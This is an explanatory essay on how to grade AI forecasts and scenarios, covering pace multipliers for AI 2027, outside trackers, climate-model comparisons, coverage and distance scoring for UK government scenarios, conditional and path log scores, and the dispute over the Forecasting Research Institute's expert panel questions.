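Brier and log scores need stated probabilities, which most published AI scenarios don't include. A grader can still check a dated story by comparing the pace of real events with its timeline. For a set of scenarios meant to span the possibilities, the grader can check whether the outcome fell within the range they cover and which scenario came closest. These methods involve more choices than a scoring rule does, and graders usually make those choices after seeing what happened.

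### The pace multiplier

In the AI 2027 scenario, which gives dates for its events, AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, ten months after the scenario was published, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's statements about 2025 with what had happened. Its main measure was a *pace multiplier*, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

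The row for the leading company's valuation is an example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October.

Pace multiplier = time the scenario took / time reality took ≈ 2.5 months / 6 months ≈ 0.42

In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Eli Lifland said the team's own figure for this row was 44%. Moving either date by a few days would explain the difference.

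When the real value hasn't yet reached the predicted one, the grader has to find when the scenario reached today's value. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%. If the scenario's score rose steadily, it passed 74.5% after 2.5 / 13, or 19%, of the forecast period, so the multiplier is about 0.19.

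AI Futures Project put the overall pace at roughly 65%, but the result depends on how one combines the rows:

| Method | Pace |
|---|---|
| Averages taken by category | 58–66% |
| Mean of the 15 single predictions | 75% |
| Median of the 15 single predictions | 84% |

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The overall mean was 0.75, so if those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight averaged about 0.53. The team preferred the category figures because its main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, not how much power companies will buy. That reason is sensible, but the choice lowered the headline figure by 10 to 20 points. Forecasters can avoid suspicion about such choices by fixing the weights when they publish a scenario.

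The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. On METR's measure of the coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model. But the graph the team originally shared contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. Readers in April 2025 saw that graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast, while 1.04 is better evidence about the model behind it.

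The lowest multiplier in the discussion was 17%, for *AI software R&D uplift*, which measures how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. Second Thoughts considered this the most important row because the story depends on AI accelerating its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown about as fast as expected, and that the figure was low because the team now thought uplift had started lower.

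A pace multiplier can't distinguish a slow rise from a low start, so graders should report the starting error separately. For example, a scenario might have an index rising from 10 to 20 in ten months. The index does rise by 10 points in that time, but better data later show that it started at 2 and ended at 12. The scenario reached 12 after two months, so the multiplier is 0.2, even though the index rose exactly as much as predicted.

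Nobody can observe uplift directly either. According to AI Futures Project, estimates of how much AI speeds up coding ranged, by August 2026, from a low of 1.04 times in a METR study to an average of 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. A multiplier calculated from these estimates mostly depends on which source the grader believes.

### Turning a pace into a date

The authors also use the multiplier to adjust their forecasts. AI 2027 has AI systems taking over all coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year, after about 33 months. At 65% of the pace, these become

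21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027

33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

This assumes that events will follow the scenario's course at a constant fraction of its speed. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow, so it moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 the team regraded the scenario and found that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as its working figure. Part of the rise may come from changes in what the team graded. It had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025, and had split its estimate of uplift into one for public AI systems and one for those inside companies. The two headline numbers therefore don't show how much progress sped up.

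At 75% of the pace, full coding automation would come in 21 / 0.75 = 28 months, or about August 2027. Kokotajlo gave this calculation little weight and moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it.

The scenario's figures for the end of 2026 will allow a harder test:

| Measure | AI 2027, end of 2026 | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | Anthropic above $65 billion by the end of July |
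| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion or $3 trillion | OpenAI seeking funds at about $1.4 trillion in late September |
| Coding tasks AI completes 80% of the time | About three work weeks | Too long for METR's tasks to confirm |
| AI software R&D uplift | 1.9 times | No agreed measurement |

The revenue figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), which relied on a single source. If the figure is right, Anthropic passed the scenario's December figure about five months early.

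AI Futures Project gave the scenario's valuation figure as $2.5 trillion, while Lifland later told a reader that the scenario seemed to show $3 trillion for December. Lifland said it had $1 trillion for April 2026. With steady percentage growth between those two points, the scenario's valuation would have passed $1.4 trillion around the end of June. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (September 2026) describes a price that OpenAI was still seeking about three months after that, which puts its pace since publication at roughly 0.8. The same row had scored 0.44 in February and looked close to on schedule in the spring. Valuations jump when companies raise money, so any single reading is unreliable.

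Three work weeks are about 120 hours, far above the 16-hour ceiling of METR's tasks, so those tasks could show that the forecast clearly missed but couldn't confirm that it was right. The target is also uncertain. The three-week figure comes from a trajectory in the April 2025 model, but in the team's newer model, a trajectory built to match AI 2027's speed reaches about a year by the end of 2026. A ten-week horizon would be well ahead of the older trajectory but far behind the newer one.

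### Sentences that pass too easily

The February grading found that most of the scenario's qualitative statements about 2025 were on schedule. Some of these could well have been wrong, such as the correct prediction that AI agents for everyday tasks would struggle to become widely used. The scenario also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead, but the team now thinks the lead was two months at most.

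Other sentences could hardly have turned out wrong. A long passage explains that AI companies write down rules for their models and train the models to follow them. This was already true in April 2025, and AI Futures Project calls it an easy prediction. The story also has coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The team didn't think people used agents that way especially often but still found the "spirit" of the prediction correct, and a prediction graded that loosely is very hard to get wrong.

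The team had more trouble grading the claim that AI systems would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, but Grok's was only partly provoked, so the team left the grade open. The exclusion still helped, because without it the team would have had to consider every offensive sentence that users had coaxed out of a chatbot.

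The August regrading found a clearer miss, which concerns governance. In the scenario's section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a priority. The team saw no sign of this consolidation. The scenario's estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to one index's figure of seven months.

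The team's biggest numerical error was also about politics. In the scenario, AI becomes much more prominent in people's minds, but the survey chosen to measure this showed no increase. AI Futures Project suspects that it picked a poor measure, since AI does seem more prominent than a year earlier. That may be true, but anyone who replaces a measure because it gave a bad result should also check whether the measures that gave good results were poor ones.

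### Outside graders

Independent graders remove one conflict of interest, but they still make many of the same choices. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's authors, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead and ten as on track, for a total of 27 (51%). Leaving out the nine that nobody could test yet would raise the share to 61%, and also leaving out the 13 marked "emerging" would raise it to 87%.

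The tracker describes most capability predictions as running late but marks only four of the 53 as "behind", so some late ones may be graded "emerging". Its grades are also checked against those of AI Futures Project where possible, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

The tracker's findings on individual subjects are more useful. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, an ability the scenario gave to a model in early 2027. The ability arrived about a year early, while benchmark results were behind the scenario's schedule. A security agency that had postponed its preparations because of the 65% figure would have been unprepared.

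An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), concluded in October that the scenario's August predictions were late "by weeks, not months". Commenters on the same results said progress was anywhere from 20% to more than 60% slower than predicted. Both descriptions can be accurate. If a result was due four months after publication and took five, it was one month late, but progress ran at 4 / 5 = 0.8 of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, events set in January 2027 would happen around June 2027.

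They also disagreed about which scores to count. The post gave Claude Opus 4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified as 80%, while AI Futures Project used 74.5%. The model apparently had many attempts at each problem to reach the higher score. For OSWorld, a test of computer use, the scenario had predicted a score on the original version, but the reported scores for newer models came from a corrected one. One commenter estimated that progress on the original was 46% slower than predicted. The post's author replied that people score about 70% on both versions, so the two are close enough to compare.

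### Two views of *Situational Awareness*

Graders can also disagree about which prediction failed worst. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and an AI arms race between the US and China. Jamie Harris assessed it in *How did Leo do* (2026), using the language model Claude for most of the analysis and another model, Gemini, to look for errors. Harris named AI revenue as the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best estimate in March was $60 billion. A reader who built a separate live scorecard chose the prediction that open-source AI would fade, because open Chinese models were only about three to six months behind the leading ones.

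Both verdicts are open to dispute. Harris graded the revenue prediction about three months before it was due, and softened the wording after a commenter objected. By mid-August, press reports put Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion and OpenAI's above $40 billion. If the prediction was about the industry's total, it came true only slightly late. The live scorecard's builder wondered whether "wrong" was too strong, because Chinese companies may have copied some of their abilities from American models.

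Another commenter pointed out that Harris's assessment gave too little space to the arms race, which is central to the essay, and Harris then added a section on it. Revenue is easy to look up, unlike the state of an arms race, so scorecards tend to favor numbers over the political claims that a reader interested in AI governance most needs to check.

The annual State of AI Report avoids much of this trouble by writing predictions that can be graded. Each has a named event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. According to State of AI Report's *Predictions*, 33 of the 69 graded since 2018 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for those that were partly right. The grades are the report's own, but an outsider could regrade the predictions and would probably get similar results.

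### How did ordinary forecasters do?

A pace of 65% is hard to judge without knowing how well other people predicted 2025. One comparison comes from the website AI Digest, which asked 421 people for forecasts to the end of that year. They weren't describing any particular scenario, so these are unconditional forecasts. Epoch AI published the results, from which one can calculate how much of the expected change took place:

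| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
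| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

Progress on the five benchmarks averaged 115% of what the median forecaster expected. The comparison isn't exact, because some people answered the survey before OpenAI's o3 raised the starting scores, and AI 2027 made predictions for only some of these measures. On SWE-bench, both AI 2027 and the survey were too optimistic.

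The scenario did much better on revenue. It gave the leading company $18 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. But the scenario was written after the survey, whose starting figure included OpenAI revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that with an up-to-date starting point of $6.4 billion, the high end of the growth rates many respondents used would have led to $19.2 billion, which would still have been too low.

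The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas. For cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed the category.

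The sample wasn't neutral, since most respondents came through AI Digest's own newsletter and social media posts, and half expected AI to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they expected public concern to grow about nine times as much as it did. AI 2027 made the same mistake, which may matter to forecasters who rely on public alarm to get an AI law passed in their scenarios.

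### What an accurate opening proves

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). A year of benchmark results therefore couldn't show which group was right about the following decade.

AI 2027 has the same problem. A commenter on Second Thoughts described it as two stories, one in which AI improves much as usual until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* who doubts the scenario's ending wrote that their own expectations about the technology don't differ significantly from it until 2027. If sceptics and believers expect the same events before then, we can't use those events to tell which group is right.

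Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance to the view that AI will take over AI research soon after 2026. Being roughly on schedule until then is 80% likely if that view is right and 60% likely if it is wrong. After seeing that events are on schedule, the analyst should give the view

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25%

Lifland believes plenty of evidence for one side or the other will appear before "strong AGI" arrives, though people will need to interpret it carefully. But the AI Futures Project expects that by the end of 2026 it will still be hard to be highly confident whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

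### Separating the "if" from the "then"

A scenario contains assumptions about what people will do, such as how many chips they will buy, and claims about what would follow. Grading a scenario on its dates doesn't separate the two. Climate scientists have the same difficulty, because a model may correctly calculate how much warming emissions cause and still get the temperature wrong if people emit less than the modelers assumed.

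Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 old projections in two ways. First, they compared projected and observed warming from each projection's publication to 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. Ten of the 17 were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

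For the second test, they allowed for differences in *radiative forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They didn't run the old models again. They calculated how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing, and did the same for the real climate:

Implied response to doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

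The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. Suppose a model assumed forcing of 2 watts and projected 1.2 °C of warming, but the real figures were 1.5 watts and 0.9 °C. The model overestimated the warming by a third, but the warming per watt was 0.6 °C in both cases, so its implied response of 3.7 × 0.6 = 2.2 °C matches the real one.

On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five that had failed on temperature now passed, and one from 1970 that had passed now failed. Several models of that period warmed too much in response to forcing because they left out the time oceans take to warm. Their forcing was also too low because they included only carbon dioxide. The two errors roughly cancelled, so grading on temperature alone would have missed both.

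The method fails when the assumed conditions differ too much from the real ones. In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues ran one model with three emissions scenarios. The two with higher emissions passed the second test, but Scenario C, in which forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000, failed it. *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a chart from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, shows both kinds of comparison for some of these old projections.

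For AI, the equivalent of forcing would be inputs such as computing power, and the equivalent of warming would be what AI can do. Suppose a scenario has companies increasing computing power 100-fold in two years and a capability index rising by 30 points, but they actually increase it tenfold and the index rises by 15. Progress over the two years is then half what the scenario predicted. But a 100-fold increase is two tenfold increases, so the index rises 15 points per tenfold increase in both the scenario and reality. The scenario overestimated investment but was right about how capability rises with computing power.

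AI 2027 seems to have made the opposite error in 2025. Computing power grew mostly on schedule but SWE-bench scores lagged, which suggests that the scenario overestimated how capable that computing power would make AI. However, AI Futures Project guesses that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If so, some of the shortfall in scores came from training runs that were smaller than predicted, but the companies publish too little for anyone to be sure.

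The same separation helps with claims about governments. If a story says that a country will pass a testing law within a year of a serious incident, the grader should count the year from when the incident actually happens, whatever date the story gave it. The August grade that marked AI 2027 wrong about China may have come too soon for a similar reason. If China's response depends on how far AI has advanced, and AI is moving at 75% of the scenario's pace, then events the scenario places in July 2026, 15 months into the story, aren't due until 15 / 0.75 = 20 months in, which is December 2026.

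Forecasters have to name a scenario's condition in advance, or they could excuse any miss by saying that the world wasn't ready yet. AI Futures Project's forecasts now apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 already partly broke this condition, so a later grader will have to decide how much delay to subtract. Legal responses are also much less regular than physics, so one country's reaction to one incident can't establish how governments respond in general. A fair test would need many countries or many incidents.

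### Coverage and distance

The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030 don't describe one expected course, so they can't be graded with a pace multiplier. They can be graded on *coverage*, which measures whether reality fell inside the set of scenarios, and *distance*, which measures how far reality was from each scenario, for example by adding up the differences on every axis.

The 2023 scenarios can't get a final grade until 2030, but the evidence GO-Science collected for its 2026 edition allows an interim check. Spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. A few companies still dominate the most advanced AI, but China now leads in models that anyone can download. In 2025, AI systems crossed thresholds for the risk of severe misuse.

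The last row of this table turns that evidence into rough scores. They are illustrative, and GO-Science hasn't endorsed them. The other scores come from GO-Science's 2023 set:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
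| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Rough position in mid-2026 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | |

AI Disappoints is the furthest away, and its account of slow progress already looks badly out of date. The Wild West, where many groups run moderately capable systems, and Knife's Edge, where a few companies control extremely capable ones, tie for the closest. The tie depends on the score for access. If a grader stresses the dominance of a few companies and gives access a 2, Knife's Edge is closer, with a distance of 4 against 6 for the Wild West. If the grader stresses the free Chinese models and gives access a 4, the Wild West is closer by the same margin. A more useful finding than either distance is that the access axis combines two questions that have turned out to have different answers, whether a few companies dominate and whether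 models are freely available.

Grading by distance also favors middling scenarios. An imaginary scenario with a 3 on every axis would be only 3 points from the mid-2026 position, closer than all five real ones. Such a scenario would not have served GO-Science's aim of stretching officials' thinking. A grader should still report its distance as a baseline, because a distance of 5 means little without one.

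The 2023 set passes easily on coverage. Its scores for capability, access and safety each span the full scale from 1 to 5, and it would fail only if use scored 1 or cooperation scored 4 or 5. Of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible combinations of scores, 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,500, or 48%, fall within the set's ranges.

The 2026 set is even harder to prove wrong. Its five scenarios include both a 1 and a 5 on all six axes, so every possible combination of scores falls within their range. Accelerate, hold and regress paths also cover every outcome, because any change in the rules counts as one of the three. An analyst deserves no credit when the outcome falls within these paths, since their definitions guarantee that it will.

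A stricter test could count only combinations within two points of some scenario. For the 2023 set, 180 combinations qualify, or 5.8% of the total, and the rough position in mid-2026 isn't one of them. Under this rule the set can fail, and a grader can see how much it ruled out. The two-point cutoff is arbitrary, so the scenario writers would have to choose it before the results come in.

They would also have to write down what each score means. Two people scoring the same year could easily differ by a point on safety. If reality was two points from the nearest scenario by one person's scores and three points by the other's, they would disagree about whether the set had passed. Graders should score separately, without having seen which scenario each score favours, and publish their disagreements.

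Finally, each edition needs its own grade. The 2023 and 2026 sets now share a name and a target year, but only the 2026 set covers close cooperation between countries. If that happens by 2030, the 2023 set will have missed it.

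## How do you score a set of scenarios that has probabilities?

When scenarios have probabilities, graders can use the Brier or log score instead of inventing a measure of pace or distance. They still have to decide how to treat a forecast whose condition never came true, how to combine several steps into one score, and who judges which scenario happened when the descriptions are vague.

### Forecasts whose condition never comes true

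Under the standard rule, a conditional forecast is scored only if its condition occurs. The analyst in the first invented country gave a testing law a 60% chance after an attributed incident and a 20% chance without one. Graders score the 60% forecast if such an incident happens and the 20% forecast if it doesn't.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained conditional probability through bets that work this way. Suppose someone sells a ticket at a price x. After an incident, the ticket pays 1 if the country gets its law and nothing if it doesn't. If there is no incident, the seller calls off the bet and refunds the price. By the analyst's own numbers, her expected profit from buying a ticket is

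0.3 × (0.6 − x) + 0.7 × 0

This is zero when x = 0.6, however likely she thinks an incident is. The fair price of the ticket is therefore her conditional probability.

Called-off scoring keeps honesty optimal for the same reason. If a forecaster believes the chance of a law after an incident is q and announces r, her expected log score is

P(C) × [q × ln(r) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − r)]

Her announcement affects only the part in brackets, which is highest when r = q because the log score is proper. The argument assumes she can't affect P(C). An expert who can talk a ministry out of adopting a bill, as in the decision-market example, may still gain by lying.

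The reward for honesty also shrinks as the condition becomes less likely. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 60% but reports 50% worsens her expected score by 0.01 if the condition is certain, by 0.003 if it has a 30% chance, and by only 0.0001 if it has a 1% chance. So the score gives her little reason to think hard about a rare disaster, even though a ministry might want her advice on it.

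Prizes can remove the incentive to report honest probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly forecasting survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and warns that large prizes for the top performers can encourage forecasters to exaggerate. Suppose nine experts all give the law a 60% chance of passing, and only the best score wins a prize. A tenth expert who also believes 60% has a better chance of winning if she reports 95%, because she will then win the prize alone if the law passes.

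Even with honest forecasters, called-off scoring leaves half of the analyst's table untested. A second analyst might think a law is 60% likely with or without an incident. If an incident happens, both analysts get the same score for their conditional forecasts, although only the first believed an incident would change the law's chances. Graders could test that belief only by comparing many countries, some with incidents and some without.

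### Scoring a whole path

A path combines several events, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken on the condition that the earlier steps have happened:

P(incident and law) = P(incident) × P(law if incident) = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log score of the path is the sum of the scores of its steps:

ln(0.18) = ln(0.3) + ln(0.6) = −1.204 − 0.511 = −1.715

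This *chain rule* works for any number of steps. A grader who scores each step as it happens gets the same total as one who waits until 2029 and scores the whole path at once. The steps can also be scored in any order. If the grader starts with the law, the analyst's numbers imply a 56% chance that an incident came first (0.18 / 0.32), and the total is again ln(0.32) + ln(0.5625) = −1.715.

The Brier score doesn't add up like this. The adviser's eight-step route to a testing law, with an 80% chance for each step, had a 17% chance overall. If the country follows the route, the log score is −1.785 whether the grader adds up the scores for the steps or scores the whole route once. The Brier scores for the steps add up to 8 × 0.04 = 0.32, but a single Brier score for the whole route is (1 − 0.168)² = 0.69. A forecaster graded by Brier score could look better or worse depending on how the grader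 divided the story.

The table gives log scores for all six paths in the invented example. The last two columns score only the country's position at the end of 2029, first with the analyst's conditional forecast and then with her overall forecast, which does not depend on whether there was an incident.

| Path | Probability | Whole path | Outcome, condition used | Outcome, condition ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
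| Incident, accelerate | 18% | −1.715 | −0.511 | −1.139 |
| Incident, hold | 9% | −2.408 | −1.204 | −0.821 |
| Incident, regress | 3% | −3.507 | −2.303 | −1.427 |
| No incident, accelerate | 14% | −1.966 | −1.609 | −1.139 |
| No incident, hold | 35% | −1.050 | −0.693 | −0.821 |
| No incident, regress | 21% | −1.561 | −1.204 | −1.427 |

If an incident leads to a testing law, taking the incident into account improves the analyst's score from −1.139 to −0.511. But if the country cuts back its rules after an incident, taking it into account worsens her score from −1.427 to −2.303. Her conditional forecast scores worse than her overall forecast on three of the six paths, which have a combined probability of 26%. So even if every number in her table is right, using the milestone will look like a mistake about one time in four.

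Path scores also look worse than scores for a single outcome, because a path forecast covers more events. In the first row, −1.715 is lower than −1.139 because the path score covers the incident as well as the law. Each score needs a baseline that covers the same events. Someone who gave all six paths an equal chance would score −1.792, and someone who gave the three outcomes an equal chance would score −1.099. If an incident and then a law occurred, the analyst's path forecast would score slightly better than its baseline, but her overall forecast of 32% for a law would score slightly worse than its baseline.

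Dividing the path score by the number of steps doesn't solve the problem, because forecasters can raise their average by adding steps that are almost certain. The first row averages −0.857 per step. If the analyst had also forecast, at 99%, that parliament would meet in 2028, her average would rise to −0.575, even though that forecast is easy to make.

### Giving credit for near misses

The log score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to the scenario that occurred. Suppose two forecasters each give a 30% chance that the country passes a testing law. The first gives 60% to the rules holding and 10% to them regressing, and the second gives the reverse. If the law passes, both score −1.204, although the second expected the rules to regress.

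The *ranked probability score* treats the outcomes as points on a scale. It adds up the probabilities from one end of the scale and compares each running total with what happened:

Ranked probability score = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)²

Here Fₖ is the total probability of the first k outcomes, and Oₖ is 1 if the actual outcome is among them and 0 if it isn't. For three outcomes, this amounts to adding the Brier scores of two yes-or-no questions. Lower is better. If an incident and then a law occur, the analyst's forecasts score as follows:

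| Question | Answer | Condition used | Condition ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the country on the accelerate path? | Yes | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.32 − 1)² = 0.46 |
| Is it on the accelerate or hold path? | Yes | (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.76 − 1)² = 0.06 |
| Ranked probability score | | 0.17 | 0.52 |

The two forecasters who tied on the log score now get 0.50 and 0.85, and the lower, better score goes to the one who expected the rules to hold. The score is proper because it is a sum of proper scores. But it can rank two forecasters in the opposite order from the log score, which some users won't want. If a law passes, a forecaster who gave 35% to a law and 60% to regress scores 0.78, while one who gave 30% to a law and 65% to hold scores a better 0.49, even though the first gave the law a higher probability.

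A grader should use the ranked score only if the outcomes have a real order. Accelerate, hold and regress are ordered if they describe how strict one set of duties is. The order isn't clear if a country can impose a new ban and postpone older duties in the same package, as the EU did in 2026. The six paths don't all fit on one scale because an incident and a testing law are different kinds of event, but a grader can still use the ranked score for the outcome in 2029.

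### How little one history proves

The analyst's country will follow only one path. To see how much evidence that gives, take the simpler question of whether there is a testing law at the end of 2029, and compare the log score of her conditional forecast with that of her overall 32%:

| What happens | Probability | Gain from using the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, law | 18% | +0.629 |
| Incident, no law | 12% | −0.531 |
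| No incident, law | 14% | −0.470 |
| No incident, no law | 56% | +0.163 |

The probability-weighted average gain is 0.075, which is the value of information calculated earlier, 0.108 bits, converted to natural logarithms. The standard deviation is 0.38, about five times as large, so luck will usually outweigh the gain on a single question.

Luck averages out over many questions. With n independent questions like this one, the standard error of the average gain is 0.38 / √n. For the expected gain to be twice the standard error,

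n = (2 × 0.38 / 0.075)² ≈ 100

With 100 questions, a forecaster whose conditional probabilities are exactly right has only about an even chance of getting a result that exceeds two standard errors. She would need about 210 questions for a four-in-five chance. Weaker milestones require more. One of the four invented forecasters thought an incident was very likely but would help the law only a little, and showing that this milestone improved the forecasts would take over 800 questions. As a rough rule, the number of questions needed is 8 divided by the expected gain, measured in natural logarithms.

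Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest a similar number for forecasting tournaments, where organisers may need 100 or more questions that resolve soon to score individual forecasters reliably. They also suggest that many organisers lack the time or money for this.

AI laws make the problem worse because the questions aren't independent. One election or one widely reported incident can affect dozens of bills. If the gains on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth about

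n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 100 questions are worth about 17. Graders therefore learn more from adding countries and years than from asking 20 more questions about the same bill.

The abstract of *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* describes one way to reduce the role of chance by comparing forecasts with other people's instead of with events. This gives a grade immediately, but a forecaster who is right when the crowd is wrong will score badly until the outcome is known.

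### When experts have to decide which scenario happened

Many published AI scenarios are harder to score than a forecast of whether a testing law will exist, because they describe a whole state of the world that no official statistic measures. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel dealt with this by having experts judge the outcome. In mid-2025 it gave respondents the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 that also appear in the survey of economists described earlier. Respondents predicted what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched AI progress. The institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 which scenario was the best match, or to ask experts from a similar mix of fields if the panel no longer exists.

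On average, the experts expected 28% of panelists to choose the slow scenario and 23% to choose the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The middle half of the experts' answers for the rapid scenario ranged from 10% to 30%. Superforecasters expected 14% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and the public expected 26%.

The first version of the paper, released on 10 November 2025, instead said that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Four days later, Bouchard (2025) criticised the scenarios in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. In later additions to the post, Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be far more than 55% sure that the candidate will win.

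An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A panelist thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be rapid. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it is, and 10% if it isn't.

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance that progress will be rapid? | 20% |
| What share of the panel will choose rapid, on average? | 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25% |
| What share is the median of her forecast? | 10% |

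The right answer to the panel's question depends on how the institute scores it. Murphy and colleagues score single-number estimates by their squared error, which rewards stating the average, so she should say 25%. If they used absolute error instead, she should say 10%. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out during the survey.

You also can't work out the probability from the share. One expert might answer 23% because he is certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid, which gives rapid progress no chance of winning the vote. Another might give the same answer because he sees a 23% chance that every panelist will choose rapid and otherwise expects none to, which gives it a 23% chance of winning.

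Bouchard had earlier objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one includes household robots and AI that can do many day-long software jobs, and respondents could not choose anything slower. Bouchard worried that this would anchor respondents, making rapid progress seem more plausible than if the lowest scenario had been close to stagnation.

Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, replied under the post, noting that such replies were not official positions of the institute. He argued that "best matching" covers slower progress too, because someone who expects stagnation can still choose the slow scenario as the closest match. He said that a fuller set of scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions allowed for very low progress. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had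 recommended a major grant to the institute, pointed out that the experts' 28% for the slow scenario doesn't suggest they thought its level of progress was very hard to reach.

Tereick's point is weak evidence against anchoring, because nobody knows what the same experts would have said about a different set of scenarios. Bouchard cited another survey of AI researchers in which asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the median date for full automation by 69 years. The only way to find out whether the scenarios had such an effect is to give different versions to randomly chosen respondents. Murphy wrote that the panel was running tests like this.

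Part of the complaint about the slow scenario is now weaker. By February 2026, METR had measured a 12-hour time horizon, which makes the scenario's claim about day-long software jobs look less extreme, although METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs. This measurement doesn't settle the claims about household robots, and a respondent in 2025 could still have wanted a lower option.

The institute accepted the criticism of how it had reported the results. By 2 December 2025, its paper said that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Murphy also agreed to add the missing words "best matching", but he defended presenting the results as probabilities, saying that the institute uses the panel's verdict as a proxy for the truth so that it can reward accuracy. The correction makes the sentence accurate, but it can't show which question respondents thought they were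 answering. Even a footnote in the paper's first version described the question as asking for a probability. The institute had already dropped another question, about AI in schools, because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

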